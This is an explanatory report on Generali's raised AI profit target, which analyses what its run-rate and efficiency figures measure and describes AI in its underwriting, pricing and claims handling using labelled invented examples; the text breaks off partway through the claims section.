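# Generali's raised AI target and its use of AI in underwriting and claims

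## What did Generali announce in November 2026?

Assicurazioni Generali is Italy's largest insurer, and its current strategic plan, Lifetime Partner 27, covers 2025 to 2027. At an investor day in London on 18 November 2026, Generali said it expected to beat every target in the plan and was speeding up its use of artificial intelligence (AI) across the business. According to Morningstar's *Generali Expects to Exceed 2027 Targets as AI Adoption Ramps Up* (2026), a Dow Jones news service report, the company expects AI to add more than €200 million in 2026 to its operating result, which measures profit from its ordinary business. The €200 million is a run-rate, meaning the yearly value of the gains once they are fully in place, so the 2026 accounts may show less.

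Generali announced the AI figure on the same day as larger ones. For example, it expects adjusted earnings per share to have grown by more than 14% a year between 2024 and 2026, against a target of 8% to 10%.

Most of the detail on AI comes from the company's press release, which Radiocor's *Generali*, an Italian news agency's dispatch, quoted at length that morning. Generali is concentrating on 16 priority use cases. A use case is one defined task to which the company applies an AI system, such as reading medical invoices. The 16 fall into four areas of work:

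- pricing, which means setting the premium for a risk
- underwriting, which means deciding which risks to insure and on what terms
- claims handling, which runs from the customer's report of a loss to payment or refusal
- operating processes, the administrative work behind the other three.

Generali's *AI & Data-Driven Excellence*, an undated account of its strategy, puts these 16 first among five priorities. The others are research partnerships, generative AI tools (which produce text and other content on request) for staff, shared analytics platforms for the business units, and rules for governing AI. The best-known research partner is the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, through its Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems. Teleborsa's *Generali, dall'AI oltre 200 milioni di euro di contributo al risultato operativo* (2026) reported that the group's "upskilling" index was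 61% at the end of September and that staff training courses increasingly covered the use of AI.

The release also said that Generali will have invested €1.2–1.3 billion in technology and AI by the end of 2027, including €0.9 billion already spent since the plan began. Marco Sesana, Generali's general manager, told reporters on 6 August 2026 that the €1.2–1.3 billion was the plan's target for technology investment and that a good part of it, though not all, would go to AI, Radiocor reported that day. He gave no split in those remarks, so dividing the €200 million AI benefit by the €1.2 billion does not give a return on AI.

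The new AI figure is higher than Generali's original one. Rosanes (2026), in *Generali raises AI target as group expects to beat all plan targets*, described the benefit as "well above original ambition" and credited the use of AI in underwriting and claims. Insurance Business, a trade publication, posted that article at 03:43 GMT on 18 November, hours before the news wires carried the investor-day figures. The higher target may therefore date from the analyst call that Generali had scheduled for 13 November, according to its *Financial Results*.

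Generali's executives grew more confident about the plan as a whole between August and November. On 6 August the chief executive, Philippe Donnet, said the group was on the right path to reach all the targets by the end of 2027, according to Radiocor. On 13 November the chief financial officer, Cristiano Borean, was "confident" of exceeding them, Teleborsa's *Generali* (2026) reported alongside the nine-month results. Five days later in London, Donnet said the group was fully on track to exceed all the targets.

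Generali's nine-month results were good and close to analysts' forecasts. Net profit rose 12% to €3.6 billion, compared with a forecast of €3.49 billion, according to Morningstar's *Generali Signals Confidence in Beating Targets After Earnings Rise* (2026). The operating result rose 8.5% to €6.45 billion, slightly below the forecast of €6.48 billion. Generali now expects to beat the targets it set in January 2025.

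### The company and its managers

Generali has its head office in Trieste, a port that belonged to Austria-Hungary until the end of the First World War, and its main markets still reflect that history. Morningstar lists Italy, Germany, Austria, and Central and Eastern Europe as the core of the business, with France an important contributor in life insurance and savings. The group has about 88,000 employees. Generali reports that it wrote €98.1 billion of premiums in 2025 and made an operating result of €8.0 billion.

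Generali sells largely through advisors. It has 163,000 of them serving 75 million customers, according to its *Lifetime Partner 27* plan. That is nearly twice its number of employees, so a large share of the advisors cannot be on its staff. Some of the AI and digital tools in the plan are for advisors, and in London Donnet described the advisors as a fundamental competitive advantage.

The business has three main parts, and AI does not bear on them equally.

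Life insurance is Generali's largest business, with an operating result of €3.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Radiocor's dispatch of 13 November. It includes savings products, payments on death and, in Generali's accounts, some health cover. Property and casualty insurance (P&C), which includes motor, home and liability cover, produced €2.86 billion. Within asset and wealth management, which manages money for the group's insurers and outside clients, asset management contributed €482 million and Banca Generali, the group's private bank, €557 million. These figures add up to more than the group's operating result of €6.45 billion, presumably because central costs and adjustments between the businesses are deducted from the total.

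Generali also expects its P&C operating result to have grown faster than its life result so far in the plan, by 12% a year between 2024 and 2026 compared with 5%, according to Teleborsa's *Generali, Investor Day* (2026). Donnet has linked AI to results most directly in P&C.

Donnet joined Generali in 2013 as head of its Italian business and has run the group since March 2016, according to Insurance Journal (2025). He presented in London with Giulio Terzariol, the deputy chief executive, and David Cis, the chief operating officer, according to Generali's list of speakers. Borean is responsible for the accounts, and Sesana has spoken to the press about technology spending. Nearly every figure on Generali's AI comes from these managers or from the company's releases. They know the business better than anyone outside it, but they have an interest in presenting a strong number to investors.

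### How an insurer earns money on a motor policy

The ways AI could add to profit are easiest to see on a single policy. The numbers in this example are invented.

A driver pays a premium of €500 for a year of motor cover. In most years the driver has no accident and the insurer pays nothing. Suppose that 8 drivers in 100 do have an accident each year, and that an accident costs the insurer €4,000 on average. The expected claims cost of the policy is then 8% of €4,000, or €320. The insurer also pays the agent who sold the policy a commission of €80, and it spends €65 on running costs such as staff, offices and computer systems. That leaves:

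€500 − €320 − €80 − €65 = €35

The €35 is an insurer's average profit per driver. It earns €500 less expenses on most drivers, loses several thousand euros on a few, and relies on having enough drivers for the average to hold. With 1,000 such policies, it takes in €500,000, pays €320,000 for 80 accidents and spends €145,000 on commissions and running costs.

Insurers sum this up in the combined ratio, which is claims and expenses as a share of insurance revenue:

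(€320,000 + €145,000) ÷ €500,000 = 93%

An insurer makes a profit on the insurance itself when the ratio is below 100%, and a loss when it is above. Here the profit is €35,000, or 7% of revenue.

AI could improve this result in three places, one of which is choosing and pricing risks. Suppose a statistical model uses the insurer's existing data to identify 50 drivers who cause 8 of the 80 accidents. They pay €25,000 in premiums, but their claims cost €32,000 and commissions on their policies cost €4,000, so the insurer loses €11,000 on them. It can raise their premiums or decline to renew their policies. If all 50 leave, revenue falls but profit rises. The insurer could also use the better information to grow by offering safer drivers lower prices and winning more of them.

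AI could also lower the cost of claims by catching repair bills that charge twice for the same part, flagging staged accidents, or identifying another insurer that should pay. If the average claim falls from €4,000 to €3,900, the insurer saves €8,000 on 80 accidents. The ratio would improve by the same amount if the insurer underpaid honest customers by €100 per claim, so a lower claims cost does not by itself show better claims handling.

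Running costs, the last of the three, might fall from €65,000 to €60,000 if software reads documents and fills in forms that staff used to handle, and the insurer then pays for fewer hours of work. The saving shows up in the accounts only if the insurer actually cuts those hours or the same staff handle more business.

| Invented example, 1,000 policies at the start | Revenue | Claims | Expenses | Combined ratio | Profit on insurance |
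|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | €500,000 | €320,000 | €145,000 | 93.0% | €35,000 |
| 50 loss-making drivers leave | €475,000 | €288,000 | €141,000 | 90.3% | €46,000 |
| Average claim falls by €100 | €500,000 | €312,000 | €145,000 | 91.4% | €43,000 |
| Running costs fall by €5,000 | €500,000 | €320,000 | €140,000 | 92.0% | €40,000 |

The combined ratio leaves out the income an insurer earns by investing premiums until it has to pay claims, sometimes years later. In the first nine months of 2026, Generali's P&C business earned about €2 billion from insurance, stable on the year before, and €853 million from investments, up from €736 million, according to Radiocor. Most of the growth in P&C profit over those months therefore came from investments, where better underwriting or cheaper claims handling would not show up.

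Generali's real combined ratio is close to the invented one. It was 92.6% for 2025, 1.4 percentage points better than in 2024, and 92.8% for the first nine months of 2026, 0.5 points worse than in the same months of 2025. If €2 billion is the 7.2% of revenue left after claims and expenses, then revenue for the nine months was roughly €28 billion, and one point on the ratio was worth about €280 million.

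In the opening speech in London, Donnet said that the combined ratio had improved significantly. Teleborsa's *Generali, Donnet* (2026) quotes two reasons from the speech: technical excellence in pricing and underwriting, and the scale of claims automation "driven by AI". The ratio did improve in 2025, but it worsened in the first nine months of 2026, when Generali had higher losses from natural catastrophes and man-made events. A few bad storms can easily hide a gain in claims handling, and a mild year can make ordinary claims handling look good. Too many factors affect the ratio for it to show how much of the change is due to AI.

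In a written statement the same day, carried by Radiocor, Donnet credited the group's rising profitability to technical excellence and to the strength of its life, P&C and asset management businesses. He mentioned AI later in the statement, as a means of continuing to improve productivity, technical skills and the tools that Generali gives its sales network.

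## What was the original AI target, and what do the figures measure?

Generali launched its Lifetime Partner 27 plan on 30 January 2025 with targets for earnings, cash, dividends and costs, but the press release from Generali (2025) gave no figure for how much AI would add to profit. It listed €1.2–1.3 billion of investment in "AI and technology" over three years and 300 specialists working full time on AI and data. Generali's managers may have given a figure for AI's benefit when they presented the plan to investors in Venice that afternoon.

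Donnet gave a figure for the original target on 12 March 2026, when Generali reported its 2025 results. In the transcript of the analyst call, Generali's *Full year 2025 results as of 31 December 2025*, he says the plan had targeted "around 300 million Euro of efficiency gains thanks to AI implementation". He said work was running ahead of the original assumptions, so Generali was raising its "2027 ambition" to more than €350 million. The increase was at least €50 million, or about a sixth.

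Rosanes reported that Generali raised the target again in November, which would put it above March's "more than €350 million", but the news reports of the investor day do not give the new 2027 figure. Radiocor and Teleborsa, which both drew on Generali's release, and the Dow Jones report carried by Morningstar all give only one figure, more than €200 million. Generali expects to reach that level by the end of 2026, so it does not indicate a cut from €350 million.

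| Date of statement | What the figure describes | Amount | Date it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2025 | AI benefit in the plan's press release | None given | – |
| 12 March 2026 | Efficiency gains from AI in the original plan | About €300 million | Not stated; presumably 2027 |
| 12 March 2026 | Raised ambition for those gains | More than €350 million | 2027 |
| 18 November 2026 | Run-rate contribution to the operating result | More than €200 million | End of 2026 |
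| 18 November 2026 | Higher AI target | Not in the news reports | Presumably 2027 |

### What a run-rate counts

Suppose an insurer introduces a tool on 1 October 2026 that saves €12 million a year, or €1 million a month. The tool adds €3 million to the 2026 operating result, but the run-rate at the end of December is the full €12 million. In 2027 the tool adds €12 million to the operating result, provided it keeps working as well as it did at first.

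The Dow Jones report called Generali's €200 million a "cumulative run-rate benefit", which is confusing because a cumulative figure often adds up several years and a run-rate covers only one. The Italian release, as Radiocor quoted it, is clearer. It describes the contribution as "complessivo a regime", or overall once everything is running normally. Generali probably added together the yearly value of all the AI tools it expects to have in place by the end of 2026, rather than adding the gains of 2025 to those of 2026.

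The difference can be large. In the invented example below, the insurer has two other tools besides the one that starts in October.

| Invented example, € million | Yearly saving | In 2025 accounts | In 2026 accounts | In 2027 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool starting 1 July 2025 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Tool starting 1 January 2026 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Tool starting 1 October 2026 | 12 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
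| All three | 24 | 4 | 15 | 24 |

At the end of 2026, this insurer could truthfully report a benefit of €15 million (what the tools added to that year's result), €19 million (what they added over two years) or €24 million (the overall run-rate). A year later, it could report €43 million by adding up all three years, without introducing any new tools.

Generali's €200 million corresponds to the €24 million in the example. The amount that will appear in the 2026 accounts depends on when the tools started, which the news reports do not cover. If their yearly value rose steadily from zero at the start of 2025 to €200 million at the end of 2026, it averaged €150 million during 2026, and the accounts would include about that much. If it rose steadily from zero during 2026 alone, the accounts would include about €100 million. If many of the tools started in December, the accounts would include less.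 The €200 million was still a forecast when Generali published it, six weeks before the end of the year.

### Can the figures be compared?

Generali described the €200 million and €350 million figures differently. Unless they measure the same thing, the figures don't show that Generali is 57% of the way to its target.

In March, Donnet spoke of efficiency gains. The term usually means doing the same work in less time or for less money. Saved time does not by itself raise the operating result.

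In its November release, Generali said AI would add to the operating result and, separately, improve efficiency. The contribution to the operating result can include gains that few people would call efficiency, such as those from a pricing model that identifies loss-making drivers. Generali aims to use AI in pricing and underwriting.

The change of wording could mean that part of the increase comes from counting more kinds of gain. The original €300 million may have covered only lower running costs, while the new target may also cover better underwriting and cheaper claims. Rosanes credited underwriting and claims with pushing the benefit up, which would fit this reading. But claims may have been in the figure from the start. On the March call, shortly before giving the €300 million figure, Donnet used claims management as an example of how AI was changing the company's processes. He described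 extra sales as possible further gains beyond the current plan, so the €350 million probably leaves out most revenue growth from AI.

#### Before or after costs

AI tools cost money to build and run, and a benefit can be stated before those costs (gross) or after them (net). Suppose the €12 million tool from the earlier example needs €2 million a year for software licences and computing, and cost €10 million to build, which the insurer spreads over five years in its accounts. The gross benefit is €12 million a year. It falls to €10 million after running costs, and to €8 million after the yearly €2 million charge for building the tool.

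Donnet did not say in his March remarks whether the €300 million was gross or net. A contribution to the operating result should be net of the cost of running the tools, since that cost reduces that result. The passages the press quoted from the November release do not confirm that Generali calculated it this way.

A company that uses AI to do the same work with fewer people may also have to pay severance. Generali counts restructuring charges as non-operating costs, and on the March call Borean told analysts to expect around €100 million of them a year in 2026 and 2027. He did not link these charges to AI. But if AI did lead to severance, the operating result would include the savings on wages and not the severance, so an AI benefit reported net of all operating costs could still exclude it.

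Generali can also change which costs it counts as operating. Borean said that from 2026 it was bringing €80 million of costs back into the operating result. This change lowers the operating result without making the company less profitable, and it could obscure a good part of a €200 million AI benefit in a year-on-year comparison.

#### Yearly or summed

The March figure of "around €300 million of efficiency gains" is also ambiguous because it could mean €300 million a year by 2027 or €300 million in total over the plan's three years. If it is a total, gains of, for example, €50 million in 2025, €100 million in 2026 and €150 million in 2027 would meet it, but the company would be only €150 million a year better off at the end.

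How demanding the target is depends on which reading is correct. If the €350 million is a yearly level, Generali has to add about €150 million in 2027 to the €200 million it expects to have in place by the end of 2026. That would be a faster pace than in the first two years of the plan, which together produced the €200 million. If the €350 million is a three-year total, the tools already in place would bring in €200 million during 2027, so 2025 and 2026 together would need to have contributed only €150 million. Under the steady build-up described above, they would have contributed €200 million, and Generali would pass its March ambition without any new tools.

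Donnet did not define the €350 million figure in his remarks, but it is more likely a yearly amount. He called it a 2027 ambition, and companies commonly state savings targets as the level they expect to reach in the final year. A yearly target would also be harder to meet, which would make a further raise in November more impressive.

#### Compared with what?

Any saving also depends on the costs it is measured against. For example, a claims department might cost €100 million in 2024 and be forecast to cost €110 million in 2027 because of higher wages and more customers. If it costs €104 million in 2027 with AI, the company can fairly say that AI saved €6 million a year, although the department costs €4 million more than in 2024. The saving would not appear in the accounts, because the €110 million is only a forecast. Donnet did not say in March what baseline Generali had used.

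#### Overlap with Generali's other cost targets

Generali's plan has two general cost targets that AI may help it meet. The first is to cut the P&C general expense (GEX) ratio by about 1.5 percentage points by 2027. This ratio divides P&C running costs, excluding commissions and sales incentives, by gross insurance revenue. The second is to improve the cost/income ratio of its insurance business by 2.5 to 3 points. This ratio compares general expenses with profit before those expenses.

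AI savings on running costs would count towards both targets, so adding the AI benefit to them would double-count some of the savings. In March Donnet cited AI and automation as helping to lower P&C expenses, which also suggests that the AI gains are partly a means of reaching the cost targets.

AI is unlikely to account for all of the improvement in the GEX ratio. Generali's P&C revenue is roughly €37 billion a year, if the first nine months of 2026 are a guide, and 1.5% of that is about €550 million. Even if the entire €350 million AI benefit came from lower P&C running costs, Generali would still need to save about €200 million more. Some of the AI benefit must also come from sources that do not affect the GEX ratio, such as life insurance or lower claims payments.

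Borean also described savings from restructuring in Italy, Germany, Spain and Portugal, where Generali is absorbing the insurer Liberty Seguros. He expects them to add slightly more than €100 million a year before tax from 2028. Later in the call he mentioned AI and restructuring as separate supports for future earnings, so the €100 million does not appear to be part of the AI target, and most of it should arrive after the plan has ended. The gains from AI and restructuring could still overlap, for example if Generali closes a back office because software now does some of its work.

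### The technology and AI budget

The €1.2–1.3 billion is the one AI-related figure Generali has published since the start of the plan, and it has not changed. A footnote to the January 2025 release defines it as the group's total 2025–2027 investment in "AI & technology strategic initiatives", on a cash basis. The budget therefore covers selected projects rather than all of Generali's IT spending. It also counts money when Generali pays it out, whereas the cost of a large software project may be spread over several years in the operating result.

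By the investor day, Generali had invested €0.9 billion, which is between 69% and 75% of the total. About 63% of the plan's three years had passed, so spending was a little ahead of an even pace. That leaves €0.3–0.4 billion for the period to the end of 2027.

The €1.2–1.3 billion budget stayed the same while the expected AI benefit rose. Generali may be getting more from each euro than it planned, or it may have moved money to AI from other technology projects. It may also be paying for some AI from operating budgets, which the €1.2–1.3 billion would not include.

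The €350 million benefit is 28% of the €1.25 billion budget. That percentage is not a return on AI, mainly because AI takes only part of the budget, as Radiocor reported from Sesana's August remarks. If AI took half of €1.2 billion, €350 million a year would be 58% of the AI spending. If it took 80%, the figure would be 36%. Both splits are hypothetical, and Sesana's remarks are consistent with either.

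Even Generali might find it hard to decide what counts as AI. In early 2026 it announced Generali Core Tech, a unit that it says has around 150 experts and that Donnet called an "AI-powered software factory" on the March call. The unit's programmers will use generative AI tools to help develop "Insurance in a Box", an insurance system that several of the group's businesses share. That system is at least partly ordinary insurance software. If Generali pays for the unit out of the €1.2–1.3 billion, it has to decide whether that money counts as AI spending. It also has to decide whether software that costs less to write counts as an AI benefit. The second decision could matter a good deal, because Sesana named software development and claims management among the areas where he saw the most potential for productivity gains.

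The periods also differ, because the budget is a three-year total while the benefit is probably for a single year. A tool that Generali pays for in 2025 could save money until 2030 or later, but dividing the benefit by the budget leaves out those later savings, as well as the cost of running the tool after 2027. It also leaves out earlier spending that contributed to some of today's gains. In the January 2025 release, Generali said technology investment under its previous plan had made its current AI work possible.

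An investor would need the AI share of the spending, the yearly running costs and the gains for each year, including years after 2027, to calculate a return. The later gains may well be larger. In March, Sesana said that some of the benefits of AI in claims management would come during the current plan and that "much more" would probably come in the next.

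## What does AI do in Generali's underwriting and pricing?

AI helps an insurer estimate what a customer is likely to cost, and it can do some of the paperwork beforehand. The underwriting systems that Generali has named mostly make these estimates, and most of them deal with buildings and bad weather.

### From application to quote

An invented application shows where the models come in. A bakery wants cover for its building and ovens against fire, flood and storms. Insurers differ in how much they automate, but the process could run like this:

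1. A broker emails a form, a surveyor's report and a list of past losses. A language model reads them and copies the address, floor area, building materials and past claims into the insurer's system.
2. Software turns the address into map coordinates and looks up facts that the bakery did not supply, such as the height of the ground above the nearest river.
3. Predictive models estimate the yearly cost of claims from each danger.
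4. Pricing software adds commission, running costs and a profit margin.
5. A set of rules sends the quote out or refers it to an underwriter, for example because the flood risk is high or the documents disagree.

Suppose the models estimate a 0.4% yearly chance of a fire and average damage of €200,000, which gives an expected cost of €800. A flood has a 0.5% chance and would cost €120,000, which adds €600. Storm damage is more likely, at 4%, but costs only €5,000, which adds €200. Expected claims are then €1,600 a year. If claims are meant to take up 64% of the premium, as in the motor example earlier, the bakery pays €2,500.

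Better terrain data might show that the bakery stands lower than the rest of its street and that the chance of a flood is really 1%. Expected claims would then rise to €2,200 and the premium to about €3,440. An insurer that still charged €2,500 would lose money on the bakery on average, but it might not find out for decades, because most years have no flood.

Misreading the documents can do as much damage as a poor flood model. If the language model records a floor area of 150 square metres instead of 1,500, every later step uses the wrong figure, and the quote may still look normal. The insurer can catch some of these errors by checking against outside data, such as the building's outline on a satellite image.

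### Predictive models and generative AI

Insurers priced policies with statistics long before the current interest in AI. A predictive model uses past policies and claims to learn how features such as a driver's age, car and address relate to the cost of accidents. Machine learning can pick up combinations that a simpler model misses, such as young drivers being a high risk mainly in powerful cars. The model outputs a number, which the insurer can test against claims kept out of the training data.

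Generative AI is more useful for the documents. Sirma Boshnakova, an Allianz executive, argued in Allianz's *Integrating ‘technology with heart’* that it could make underwriters more precise by drawing on unstructured data, such as letters and reports, that does not fit neatly into a table. An AI agent can carry out several steps by itself. For example, it might detect that the surveyor's report is missing, request it from the broker and run the pricing model once the report arrives.

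On the March 2026 call, Sesana said that agent technology was at an early stage but that Generali's motor pricing was already "very much personalized", according to the company's transcript. He thought motor pricing could still become more selective. Any new AI benefit there therefore comes from improving models that already work, and it is probably smaller than the gain from introducing them.

Generali also has a loose target for generative AI. Its annual report, *Relazione Annuale Integrata e Bilancio Consolidato 2025*, says that all business units should be scaling up high-impact applications under the plan. The target is based on the number of units doing this, so a unit could meet it with tools unrelated to underwriting.

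News reports on the November 2026 announcement did not name any of the 16 priority use cases or give a separate benefit for pricing or underwriting. The clearest descriptions of Generali's underwriting systems are from a year earlier.

### Location data and storm models

Sesana described two of these systems on 13 November 2025, in remarks published in Generali's *Nine months 2025 results as of 30 September 2025*. One, the Group Geospatial Platform, gives underwriters location-based information. By then it was live in Italy, France and Spain and in Global Corporate & Commercial, the group's worldwide business for companies. Generali planned to add more business units in 2026.

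A platform like this can help an insurer decide whether to insure a particular building and at what price, as with the bakery. It can also help the insurer decide how many buildings to insure in the same area. Five hundred homes beside one river may each look like an acceptable risk, but a single flood could damage them all. Insurers call this build-up of risk "accumulation", and an underwriter who looks at one application at a time can easily miss it.

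Sesana did not say how much of the platform is AI. Ordinary software can look up an address on a flood map, while estimating the age of a roof from a photograph takes machine learning. If Generali counts the whole platform as AI, its AI benefit will include some gains from having better maps.

The other system is a machine-learning model for windstorms and severe convective storms, which are thunderstorms strong enough to produce large hail, violent gusts or tornadoes. It combines Generali's claims records with outside weather data. Sesana said that Italy, France and the Czech Republic had this kind of modelling and that other countries would follow soon.

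Weather records give the size of the hail in a town but not the damage to roofs, so an insurer has to combine them with claims records, which give the cost of repairs but not the weather at each address. Suppose 1,000 insured buildings were hit by four-centimetre hail in past storms, and 200 of the owners made claims averaging €6,000. Hail of that size therefore costs an average of €1,200 per building. The insurer should allow €60 a year for each building in a town that gets such hail once every 20 years, and €120 in a town that gets it every 10 years. A real model would also account for roof materials, the age of the building and the many sizes of hail.

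Very large storms are hard to model because they are rare. A model may have data on thousands of claims from small hailstorms but on only a few of the worst storms. Old weather records also become a poorer guide as the climate changes.

Generali says risk models from its internal Climate Hub help its business units assess and price risks. The hub works with the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which said it would learn from Generali how insurers use data from Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme.

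Several outside companies supply data or models as well:

- Intermap provides three-dimensional terrain data and analysis of natural hazards. Generali uses them for corporate, small-business and retail customers and has extended the work to Poland, Hungary and Slovenia, Life Insurance International reported.
- Ticinum Aerospace developed Deep Property with Generali. The system estimates a building's number of floors, year of construction and materials from satellite data and street-level images, according to Insurance Business.
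- Descartes Underwriting uses machine learning and data from satellites, weather stations and sensors to design parametric insurance, Life Insurance International reported during the Covid-19 pandemic. Generali (2026) renewed that partnership in September.

Parametric insurance pays an agreed sum when a measurement, such as wind speed, passes a set level. If a policy pays €100,000 for gusts above 150 km/h and the yearly chance of such a gust is 1%, the expected payout is €1,000 a year. The insurer does not need to know how sturdy the building is, so the price depends almost entirely on the weather model. The customer takes the risk that a weaker gust destroys the roof and the policy pays nothing.

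Some of these tools are older than the current plan. Qorus' *AI augmented underwriting using geospatial data* (2021) records that Generali was already using Deep Property in its corporate business in 2021, when it entered the system for an industry award. If Generali measures its AI benefit from the start of 2025, the gains from tools it already had should not count toward that benefit.

#### What could the storm models be worth?

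Sesana gave no results for the geospatial platform or the storm model, although in the same speech he gave figures for a claims tool in Austria. The money at stake can be estimated from Generali's 2025 budget for natural catastrophes, which Borean said on the November 2025 call was 2.8 percentage points of the combined ratio. That is about €1 billion at the group's current P&C revenue of roughly €37 billion a year.

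If better storm models let Generali avoid or charge properly for 5% of that cost, it would gain around €50 million a year, a quarter of the €200 million AI benefit. The 5% is only an illustration.

Yearly swings in storm losses would hide such a gain in the accounts. Borean said catastrophe losses before reinsurance (the cover insurers buy for themselves) were well above expected in 2023 and 2024, and well below budget in the first nine months of 2025. A better check would be to run the model on past storms not used to develop it and compare its estimates with the claims Generali paid.

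### How a better estimate becomes profit

In the earlier motor example, 1,000 drivers each paid €500, costs other than claims were €145 per driver, and the average profit was €35. Now suppose the safer 500 drivers cost €240 each in claims and the riskier 500 cost €400 each. At a single price of €500, the insurer earns €115 on each safer driver and loses €45 on each riskier one.

A model that can distinguish the groups lets the insurer charge them different prices. The effect on its profit depends on whether its rivals can do the same. The table holds other costs at €145 per driver, and the numbers of drivers who switch are assumptions.

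| Invented example | Safer drivers | Riskier drivers | Profit on insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurer can tell the groups apart | 500 at €500 | 500 at €500 | €35,000 |
| Only this insurer has the model | 600 at €450 | 300 at €580 | €49,500 |
| Only a rival has the model | None | 500 at €500 | –€22,500 |
| Every insurer has the model | 500 at €420 | 500 at €580 | €35,000 |

When only this insurer has the model, it cuts the price for safer drivers by €50 and attracts 100 more of them. It raises the price for riskier drivers by €80, so 200 of them leave and the 300 who stay become profitable.

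When only a rival has the model, the rival offers the safer drivers €420 and takes them all. The first insurer then faces what economists call adverse selection, because it keeps only the riskier drivers, at a price that was right only for both groups together.

When every insurer has the model, competition pushes each group's price down to its cost plus the usual €35. The insurer earns €35,000, the same as before anyone had a model. Safer drivers pay €80 less than at the start and riskier drivers pay €80 more, so the main effect is to move money between customers.

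The insurer could still report a large AI benefit in that last case. Without the model it would be losing €22,500, so it could fairly say the model is worth €57,500 a year, even though its profit has not grown.

### Can Generali keep the gain?

Insurers can buy much of what goes into these models or get it for free. Intermap and other suppliers can sell to more than one insurer, and ECMWF's director-general, Florian Pappenberger, stressed that the centre wants its datasets to be open. *Copernicus for Insurance*, from the EU's space agency (EUSPA), quotes Sandro Senaldi, a chief underwriting officer, who found Eoliann's satellite-based AI models valuable for judging climate risks.

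Generali's rival Unipol, the market leader in P&C insurance in Italy, has its own catastrophe modellers, one of whom described the work in *Natural Catastrophe Modelling for the Risk Industry* (Persiano, 2026). AXA is speeding up its use of AI and wants to win market share, according to il Giornale's *AXA accelera sull’intelligenza artificiale* (2026). To do that, it would have to take some customers from companies like Generali.

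Competitors can buy the same weather data as Generali, but not its claims records, which show, for example, how hail damaged the roofs it insured. This advantage should be greatest where Generali has many customers and the danger is rare enough that smaller insurers have few claims to learn from. In Italy, though, Unipol presumably has comparable property and casualty claims records.

Italy's market for catastrophe cover is also growing. Its 2024 budget law introduced a requirement for companies to insure their property against natural disasters such as floods, landslides and earthquakes. Many of the new customers may never have bought this cover and so have no claims history, which means the insurer's estimate depends more on location and building data. This makes a good model more valuable, and a competitor that has one could win more valuable business.

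Motor insurance makes up about a third of Generali's P&C portfolio. In the first nine months of 2025, the average premium in the group's ten largest motor markets rose by more than 7%, while the expected cost of claims per policy rose by about 1%. Sesana attributed the gap to higher prices, less frequent claims in most countries and moderate inflation in repair costs. He singled out Germany, where Generali had raised prices by double digits three years in a row. Insurers can raise prices without AI, so the wider margin is not evidence of better models.

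By March 2026, Terzariol expected the average motor premium to rise by only 4% to 5% during the year. If claims costs rose by 3%, as they might in a year like 2024, the gap between premium growth and claims inflation would shrink to between one and two percentage points. He said motor was more competitive than the rest of P&C and that Generali, which had been willing to lose customers to raise prices, was now changing that balance.

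AI could also make customers switch insurers more quickly. On the same call, a UBS analyst asked whether chatbots might make European insurance markets work more like price comparison websites. Sesana replied that language models could influence where new customers go and that Generali was working on its digital presence. If more people ask a chatbot to find the cheapest policy, an insurer that overcharges safer drivers will lose them to rivals faster.

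### Unfair or opaque prices

The main objection to finer pricing is that it can be unfair to the people who pay more. Some riskier drivers in the example could drive more carefully, but others may simply live near a dangerous junction. The owner of a bakery on low ground cannot easily move it, and if the bakery is in Italy, the law requires it to buy catastrophe cover.

Insurance also relies on customers sharing risks. Sesana thought some of Generali's policy terms should stay broad so that customers with different risks continue to support one another. He was more open to personalising prices further. But personalised prices also separate customers by risk, and customers would have no risk left to share if an insurer could forecast each person's claims perfectly.

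Better estimates can also help people whose risk a crude model overstates. An insurer that knows only the postcode may refuse to insure any building in a flood-prone town, even those on a hill. With terrain data, it can cover the buildings on the hill at a normal price.

Discrimination in pricing can be hard to detect. A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice has barred insurers in the EU from charging men and women different premiums for the same new policy since December 2012. A model that isn't given a customer's sex may still reproduce part of the difference through the type of car or the customer's occupation. The more features the model combines, the harder it is for the insurer to notice this, or to tell a customer why a premium went up.

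Two sets of EU rules address these problems, and they cover different lines of business.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems for assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk. Developers of these systems must manage their risks, check the quality of the data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. An insurer must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before it first uses such a system. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

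In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national insurance supervisors, issued an opinion telling them how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. Under the opinion, insurers should match their controls to the harm a system could do. It covers fairness, data quality, record-keeping, explanations and human oversight. It creates no new legal duties, and it applies to automated claims decisions as well as pricing.

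| What the AI system prices | High-risk under the AI Act? | Within EIOPA's 2025 opinion? |
|---|---|---|
| Life or health cover for an individual | Yes | No |
| Motor, home or liability cover | No | Yes |
| Property cover for a company | No | Yes |

The stricter rules therefore do not apply to Generali's motor pricing, storm models or property tools. They matter more for its life and health business, where it has said much less about how it uses AI to set prices. In *AI/Gen AI Adoption*, Generali promises ethical governance and human oversight across the group. For that oversight to work in pricing, the underwriter needs to see why the model produced a price and have the authority to change it.

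## What does AI do in Generali's claims handling?

Generali has reported more results for AI in claims than in underwriting, and most of them measure speed or work saved. Paying claims correctly matters at least as much, because an insurer spends far more on paying claims than on handling them.

### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a delivery van backs into a parked car. The owner's policy covers damage to the car, less the first €300, and the repair costs €2,400. The owner's insurer pays €2,100 and then tries to recover it from the van's insurer. The table shows how AI could help at each step, although insurers differ in how much they automate.

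| Step | What AI can do | Where a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Answer the customer, ask for missing photos and sort the claim by type | When someone is hurt or the customer asks for a person |
| Document reading | Copy the date, number plate, parts and prices from the garage's estimate | When a document is illegible or two documents disagree |
| Cover check | Find the relevant policy clause, while ordinary software checks the dates | When the wording is open to interpretation |
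| Damage estimate | Compare the photos and prices with past repairs | When the damage is costly or hidden |
| Fraud check | Look for warning signs, such as a photo from an earlier claim | Whether to investigate, and whether there was fraud |
| Decision | Approve a small, clear claim or suggest an amount | When the claim is large, disputed or suspicious |
| Payment | Very little, since ordinary software sends the money | When the bank details look wrong |
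| Recovery from third parties | Notice in the accident report that the van driver was at fault | Whether to pursue the other insurer if it disputes the claim |

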